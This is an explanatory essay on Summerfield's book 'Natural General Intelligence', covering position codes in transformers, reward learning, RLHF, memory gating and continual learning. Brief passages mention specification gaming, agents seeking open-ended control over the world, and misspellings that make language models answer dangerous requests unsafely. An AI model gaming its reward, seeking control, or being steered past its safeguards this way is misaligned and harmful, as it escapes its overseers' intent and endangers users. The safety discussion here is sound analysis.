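Summerfield's group later built a network that works this way. In *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024) trained it to count one to five copies of a letter in an image, using only the letters B, C, D and E. They then tested it on F, G, H and J at new brightness levels. The network received a series of glimpses with the coordinates of each, and it scored 99.0% on images like those in training and 97.1% on the new ones. A standard image network that took in the whole picture at once scored 99.9% and 63.0%. Guessing would give 20%.

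Removing the coordinates of the glimpses cut the network's score on the new images to 48.0%, while removing their content cut it only to 80.4%. If a network gets three identical glimpses of a letter without their locations, it can't tell whether there are three letters or it has looked at the same one more than once. The pattern also resembles the effects of brain damage in patients. Damage to the parietal cortex often impairs counting, while damage to the temporal lobe, which the ventral stream runs through, has a much milder effect.

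This is good evidence that a separate code for position helps with counting. It is weaker evidence that agents discover space by acting in it, because the researchers gave the network ready-made coordinates and also trained it to produce a map of where the letters were. The experiment only involved counting up to five letters, so it doesn't test the 2020 paper's broader proposal that the parietal cortex handles relations between abstract ideas in much the same way as positions in space.

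### How transformers keep track of what and where

In January 2023, Summerfield extended the idea to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He told Brain Inspired that nobody knew why transformers were so good, but he guessed that, like the primate brain, they explicitly represent both what is in a scene or sentence and where it is.

A transformer relates the items in a sequence to one another through a process called attention. Take the incomplete sentence "the cat sat ? the mat". For each position, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To fill the gap, it compares the query at the gap with the key of every other word, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A high total means that the word is relevant. It then turns these totals into weights and blends the values in those proportions. Leaving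 out a scaling factor:

weight of a word = exp(its total) / sum of exp(total) over all the words

result = sum of weight × value

If three words had totals of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Attention on its own ignores word order, so it would treat "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" as the same. Designers therefore give each word a code for its position. Older recurrent networks took in words one at a time, so order affected the result, but they had no explicit code for it. Summerfield thinks image generators can draw a blue tomato on top of a pink banana on request because of this explicit position code.

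He credited much of this idea to James Whittington and Tim Behrens. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021), Whittington, Warren and Behrens had linked transformers to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. They trained a modified transformer to predict what it would find next on a walk. Suppose it starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, and then goes west. It should predict the cat, although it has never gone west from the pig, because the four moves make a loop. A network that learns this rule from many maps can apply it to new ones.

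An ordinary transformer typically adds the position code to the word's code and works with the sum. Whittington and colleagues kept the two codes separate, so that the queries and keys depended only on position and the values only on what was there. They also let the network learn its own position codes and update them with each move. Some of these codes came to resemble grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. Other units resembled place cells, which fire at particular spots.

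The researchers say that this resemblance is not why they consider transformers close to the brain. Their case rests on algebra. Whittington and Behrens had earlier helped to build a model of the hippocampus called the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which recalls memories roughly as follows:

recalled memory = sum of (match between the query and each stored memory) × that memory

This is attention without the step that turns the totals into weights. The link is therefore between transformers and one theory of the hippocampus, and it depends on how accurate that theory is. Summerfield's account also concerns a different brain region. As Whittington and colleagues note, people with major hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so if the brain does something like this for language, it probably does it outside the hippocampus.

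Summerfield's conjecture would be weakened if a network with no explicit code for position recombined concepts as well as a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. It would also be weakened if networks with both codes still failed. Something like this happened in Barrett's experiment, where the best network labelled every picture with its place in the grid and still couldn't generalise beyond its training range. That result isn't decisive, though, because the labels didn't include the positions of the shapes within each picture.

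A bigger problem is that new architectures alone don't make networks systematic, even when the training data are systematic, as Griffiths and colleagues report. Meta-learning helps a lot. It trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, and it has made even small networks better at combining familiar pieces in new ways. Explicit codes for content and position are at most part of the reason transformers work so well.

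### Learning about the world from text

Summerfield has since sided more firmly with learning. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 637* (2026), he and the host argued that large models had vindicated the people who wanted machines to learn from data instead of following rules. He pointed out that brains are messy and unstructured inside, yet they work. He was surprised that "language contains enough structure" for a model to work out things about the world that you would expect it to need to see. According to Publishers Weekly's 2024 review of his second book, *These Strange New Minds*, he also argues that people learn essentially by prediction, with the same trial-and-error strategy as language models.

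His diagnosis of the dispute still holds, because he had always said that structure could emerge from training under the right biases, and a transformer has biases of its own. His account of abstraction needs more revision. A model trained only on text has no eyes or hands to move, but it can apply "three" to things that never appeared in its training data, so acting in space can't be the only way to learn the concept.

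Summerfield could reply that people with eyes and hands wrote the text. In that case, his theory might explain how abstract concepts arose, but engineers might not have to copy the process. He had already moved partly toward this view in 2023, when his explanation of transformers kept the code for position but dropped the movements that were supposed to create it.

Others still think bodies matter. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) attribute the remaining limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. They count embodiment among the essential ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has no body, has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Although a proof is different from a symphony, it is the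 sort of intellectual achievement that their view makes surprising.

The best recent evidence against the learning side comes from Griffiths and colleagues, who are largely sympathetic to it. One of them, Brenden Lake, co-wrote a 2017 paper on neural networks called *Still Not Systematic After All These Years*. The group now concludes that, by the standards researchers apply to people, networks recombine concepts about as well as people do. Summerfield had complained that critics never made this kind of concession. But the group still finds a gap between networks and people. Image models sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, or fail when a request combines many attributes or asks for a rare combination. A misspelling or changed capitalization can get a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. People are inconsistent too, and often judge an argument by whether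 they believe its conclusion, so a perfectly systematic machine would be a poor model of them.

The difference in how much data each needs is harder to dismiss. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas people need 10 million to 100 million. Models trained on that many words have a much less impressive command of language. Either children start with better inductive biases for language than these networks, or looking, reaching and talking to people teaches them a great deal that the networks have to get from more text.

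## Reward and memory, and what AI took from brain science

Chapter 6 of *Natural General Intelligence*, "The value of action", covers how animals and machines learn to choose what to do. Chapter 7, "The control of memory", covers how they hold information until they need it. These chapters also help test whether understanding the brain has helped people build AI, because reinforcement learning developed alongside theories of animal learning, and Summerfield thinks it has influenced psychology and neuroscience more than any other branch of machine learning.

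### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. At each step it is in some state, such as a position in a game of Go. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and ends up in a new state. Rewards often come late. A Go player may make a hundred moves before finding out who won, and then has to work out which moves helped.

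One solution is to learn a value for each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. After each step, the agent corrects the value of the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the old state, V(s′) is the value of the new one, r is the reward and α is the learning rate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected. Suppose V(s) = 0.5, r = 1, V(s′) = 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55.

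This is the slot-machine formula with one extra term, γ × V(s′), which lets value spread backwards in time. For example, a light might always come on one step before the state that is now worth 0.55. The light's value starts at 0 and it brings no reward itself, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.55 − 0 = 0.495, so its value rises to about 0.05. After enough repetitions, the agent learns to expect a reward when the light comes on.

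Some brain cells behave as if they were calculating this error. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, described recordings from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys that got a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, the juice was unexpected, which is a positive error, and most of the neurons fired a burst just after it arrived. After several days of training, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice, which was now expected and so produced no error. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, which is a negative error, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due.

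The fit depended partly on an assumption about time. To get the dip at the right moment, Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate signal for every time step after the light. They acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain does this.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced the learning method to psychologists and biologists in the early 1980s. According to Schultz and colleagues, it was originally inspired by data on how animals learn to predict things. In one well-known effect, a rat that already knows a light means food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer surprises it. The idea therefore went from animal psychology to computer science and then to neuroscience, where it met some resistance. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that an earlier paper was rejected seven times before it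 came out in 1996.

### Is reward enough?

In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup argued in a paper called *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce behaviour with most, if not all, of the attributes of intelligence. An animal that has to keep finding food, for example, will do better if it can see, remember and plan, so learning to get food could produce all of these abilities. DeepMind's experience with Go made the idea more attractive. Its program AlphaGo first learned from human games, but a later version that learned only by playing against itself became even stronger.

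Summerfield argues in his book against the thesis that reward is enough, and he went into more detail on the Brain Inspired podcast. He said that anyone can write down any aim as a reward, including curiosity or making accurate predictions. If all of these count, no observation could show that reward isn't enough. Herbert Roitblat made a similar complaint in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calling the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

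Summerfield thinks the paper's real claim is that the reward function can be simple enough for a researcher to write down, and he believes this is wrong. The designer of an Atari game can decide how many points each event is worth. In life, nobody hands out points for being nice to colleagues or enjoying the sunshine, and an AI researcher can't assign a value to everything in the natural world, such as 10 points for a sunset and 30 for a football match.

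He also thinks that rewards in nature are intrinsic, meaning that the agent generates them itself. The world supplies only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and the animal's own brain produces the dopamine signal. He therefore disagrees with the usual picture, used in typical programs, in which the environment sends the agent observations and, separately, rewards. But an agent free to decide what is good could decide that watching television on the sofa is good, and stay there until it starved. Evolution must have constrained animals' rewards so that their behaviour stayed useful, and Summerfield wants neuroscientists to find out how.

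Where the reward comes from matters less to the argument than Summerfield suggests. A defender of the thesis could treat the dopamine system as part of the learner's environment without changing the mathematics, and Summerfield conceded that you can "shoehorn everything" into reinforcement learning. His case depends mainly on whether a simple reward would be enough. Evolution is an awkward example for him, because natural selection produced people by a very simple criterion, favouring whatever leaves more descendants. He allowed that optimisation might reasonably describe evolution, but not what one person learns in a lifetime. Someone visiting a new city, for example, gets by on rough assumptions, misunderstands a lot and forgets most of it after going home.

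Barto similarly said, in IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, that people's reward functions come from mechanisms that evolved over millions of years, and he recommended giving AI systems several reward signals instead of one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) also argued, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, that a single number is not enough, at least for a machine that people want to share their values.

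Silver worked at DeepMind, as Summerfield did when he wrote the book. Summerfield called the paper's claim defensible and said its authors had thought deeply about the problem for many years. He still disagreed with them, despite any bias he may have had towards DeepMind's work. Later progress hasn't settled whether the claim is right. Language models learn first by predicting text and only afterwards from rewards, so their success doesn't show what reward could do alone.

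### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Parts of the essay bear on Summerfield's objections, though they didn't write it as a reply to him. They argue that AI has relied too heavily on human data, and that future agents should learn from long streams of their own experience. They want the rewards to come from measurable effects in the world. For an agent helping someone get fit, for instance, the reward might be based on the person's heart rate and sleep.

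TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes how the agent could adjust its reward function as the user's goals change, adding new measurements and dropping those that no longer matter. A small amount of human guidance would then direct a much larger amount of learning. This answers Summerfield better than a single formula would, because nobody has to specify the value of every experience, such as seeing a sunset, in advance.

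But much of the difficulty then lies in the process that chooses the measurements. *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards or what should happen when two of them conflict. For example, someone training for a marathon may get fitter but sleep worse. An agent that tracks both needs information about which matters more to the runner, and Summerfield doubted that anyone could write that kind of thing down.

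Silver has not softened his view. In the abstract of his Cambridge talk *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025), he calls the move from human data to experience "inevitable". His examples were AlphaZero, which beat champions at Go, chess and shogi; AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad; and DiscoRL, which discovered reinforcement learning algorithms better than any human-designed ones. These results are impressive, but a game has a winner and a computer can check a proof, so they offer little guidance on what an agent should do when there is no such measure of success.

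### Who sets the goal?

Summerfield sees a safety problem in letting agents generate their own rewards. A researcher who rewards an agent for eating apples can be fairly sure it will do something like that, though it may still score points in a way nobody intended, which researchers call specification gaming. He considers the risks much more severe when the agent makes up its own values or pursues something as open-ended as control over the world. He said there are lots of ways to have control over the world, and "some of them might not be so good for people".

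Paul Middlebrooks, the podcast's host, objected that if a programmer gives an agent curiosity, the goal isn't really the agent's own. That's true, but the programmer still hasn't chosen what the agent will be curious about, so she has much less idea of what it will do.

Silver and Sutton are more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they suggest that an agent in constant contact with the world could notice the unintended consequences of its actions and adjust, while users' feedback corrects its rewards. They also expect slow processes such as medical trials to hold back reckless progress. That last safeguard only helps when the agent needs such a process to reach its goal, so it doesn't slow an agent that works entirely on computers.

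In the interview, Summerfield preferred a different source of reward, namely other people. Children learn to be very sensitive to what others think of them, and he thought an AI system should be too. By January 2023, companies were already training chatbots this way, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula looks like the one for choosing between slot machines:

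probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Summerfield asked whose preferences should count. Suppose 60% of people like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones. Under the formula, a blunt answer would score about 0.41 higher than a gentle one. A chatbot that maximised its score would then be blunt with everybody, including the 40% who prefer gentle answers. He worried in particular that systems might satisfy only educated Western people, or give too little weight to historically marginalised groups.

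He said he barely covers this in *Natural General Intelligence*, although his research group had worked on it for years. It's a significant gap, because he asks how animals come to want things but says little about how a machine could learn what people want. His later suggestion is closer to Silver and Sutton's than it first appears. They object to rewarding an agent based on what a person thinks of its plan before it acts. A cook who rates a recipe after eating the cake is still giving human feedback, but the feedback is based on how the cake turned out.

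### Holding a memory steady

An agent that pursues a goal has to remember things while it does so. Older recurrent networks were bad at this because each new item they read altered the memory. If a network keeps 90% of a stored number at every step, only about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, gets around this with gates:

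c_t = f × c_(t−1) + i × g

The new memory, c_t, is a mixture of the old memory, c_(t−1), and new information, g. The forget gate, f, sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate, i, sets how much new information to add. The network calculates both gates at every step, as numbers between 0 and 1. For example, if the memory is 0.8 and the new information is −0.3, the memory stays at 0.8 for as long as f = 1 and i = 0. If f = 0 and i = 1, the network replaces it with −0.3. A further gate controls when the memory affects the output, so the network can store something before using it. It could store the fact that "keys" is plural in "the keys to the old cabinet are missing" until it has to choose between "is" and "are".

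Neuroscientists have a similar theory of working memory. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps information active, and the basal ganglia, structures deep inside the brain, act as a gate that controls when that information changes. Summerfield describes the parallel in chapter 7. He thinks gating works because it suits a world in which people often need to put information aside and come back to it later.

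A parallel doesn't prove that one field borrowed from the other. Summerfield told Brain Inspired he didn't know whether Schmidhuber would say neuroscience had inspired him. Middlebrooks added that neuroscientists tend to seize on each new AI model as a possible theory of the brain, and that they had also compared the LSTM with columns of neurons in the cortex. If people can match one network to two quite different parts of the brain, neither match is strong evidence on its own.

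If engineers and evolution did arrive at gating independently, that would support Summerfield's claim that the problems an intelligent system faces narrow the possible solutions. It would also show that engineers can find such a solution without looking at a brain.

### Learning one task after another

Brains have had a clearer advantage over neural networks in learning several tasks one after another. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on a second task can overwrite the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, including Summerfield as senior researcher, tested people and networks on the same problem in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018).

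About 200 people played a gardening game in which they had to learn which trees to plant in two gardens. A tree's leafiness determined how well it grew in one garden, and its number of branches did in the other. Nobody told the players this. They had 200 training trials for each garden. Some players finished all 200 trials in one garden before moving to the other, some switched every 20 trials, some switched every two, and the rest saw the gardens in random order. Everyone then took a test with new trees, no feedback and the gardens mixed at random.

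People who had learned one garden at a time did better on a randomly mixed test than those who had practised with randomly mixed gardens, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47). They did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although they had experienced only one change in training. Their mistakes suggested that they had learned two separate rules, while the other players were more likely to blend the rules into one.

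Image-recognition networks showed the opposite pattern. They soon reached the highest possible performance on both gardens with mixed training, but when they trained on one garden at a time, their performance fell to chance after each switch.

A popular explanation of how brains avoid forgetting is that the hippocampus replays old memories, mixing them with new experiences. AI researchers use a version of this when they train networks on stored moments from earlier in a video game. But replay can't fully explain the gardening result, in which people who learned in blocks did better than those who learned from a mixture. If replay only turned the blocks into a mixture, the two groups should have done about equally well.

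Flesch and colleagues thought prior knowledge was part of the answer. In another experiment, players who already tended to sort the trees by leafiness and branchiness gained more from learning one garden at a time. The researchers then gave a network a similar head start by training it on pictures of trees before it learned about the gardens. This reduced its forgetting but did not eliminate it. But for people, the order of training made no significant difference to scores when the rules combined leafiness and branchiness in a way that was hard to put into words.

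Other experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond trees. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, volunteers who read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next also learned better when the stories came in blocks. Summerfield's group has since used the gardening data to test a network that keeps its tasks separate. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* adds to an ordinary network a "sluggish" signal that carries over some information about the previous task, and a rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. This work uses a network to explain how people learn, so it contributes mainly to psychology.

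Developers of language models have largely avoided the problem by shuffling their training data, the machine equivalent of mixing up the gardens. They can't shuffle the experiences of the lifelong learning agents that Silver and Sutton want, because such agents have to take experiences in the order they come. If anyone builds these agents, the way people keep their tasks separate could become much more useful to engineers.

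### What AI owes to brain science

Summerfield disagrees with the AI researchers, mostly newer ones, who say that AI has never learned anything from the brain. He points out that many of the people who built the first successful neural networks had trained in psychology or neuroscience, or had said that these fields inspired them. One of his best examples is reinforcement learning, whose founders drew on experiments with animals. He also says that, in one paper, neuroscientists based a powerful version of meta-learning directly on ideas about the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia.

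The transformer counts against Summerfield's claim that neuroscience has helped AI. He said that its inventors definitely didn't get the idea from a neuroscience textbook, although the relevant ideas may have been "in the ecosystem". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who wants AI researchers to learn more from brains, told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers are "almost a counter-example" to brain-inspired AI, because they look very little like anything he expects to find in a brain. Summerfield compared transformers with the visual system after engineers had built them, so his comparison can't show that neuroscience helped the engineers.

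The neuroscientist Renato Duarte looked for a more systematic answer by analysing which papers in each field cite the other. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he concludes that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. He thinks the way recent AI works owes surprisingly little to neuroscience. A commentary in The Transmitter's *Machine learning* section argues that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence. This is plausible, since an engineer can use prediction errors without citing, or even knowing about, the animal experiments that inspired them.

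In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives a reason to expect AI to draw less and less on brain science. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have eventually far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a clever design that saves computation soon loses its advantage. He advises researchers to stop building in simple ideas about how minds represent things such as space and objects, and to build only methods that can discover such representations. This directly challenges Summerfield's theory of abstraction, which relies on a separate code for space.

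Sutton's lesson is less of a challenge to the rest of the book. He helped develop a learning method that came from studying animals, and it is the kind of general method he recommends. His lesson therefore allows researchers to borrow from brains, provided they borrow ways of learning and not the results of learning. Prediction errors clearly meet that condition. Gating probably does too, because an LSTM learns what to remember.

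The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) introduces an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, about how neuroscience and AI diverged and where they might still meet. An illustration caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still offer AI new insights in the long term. Summerfield would agree with the first point, since he considers AI's usefulness to neuroscience beyond dispute. The second is close to his subtitle, *How Understanding the Brain Can Help Us Build AI*, but the caption places that help further in the future.
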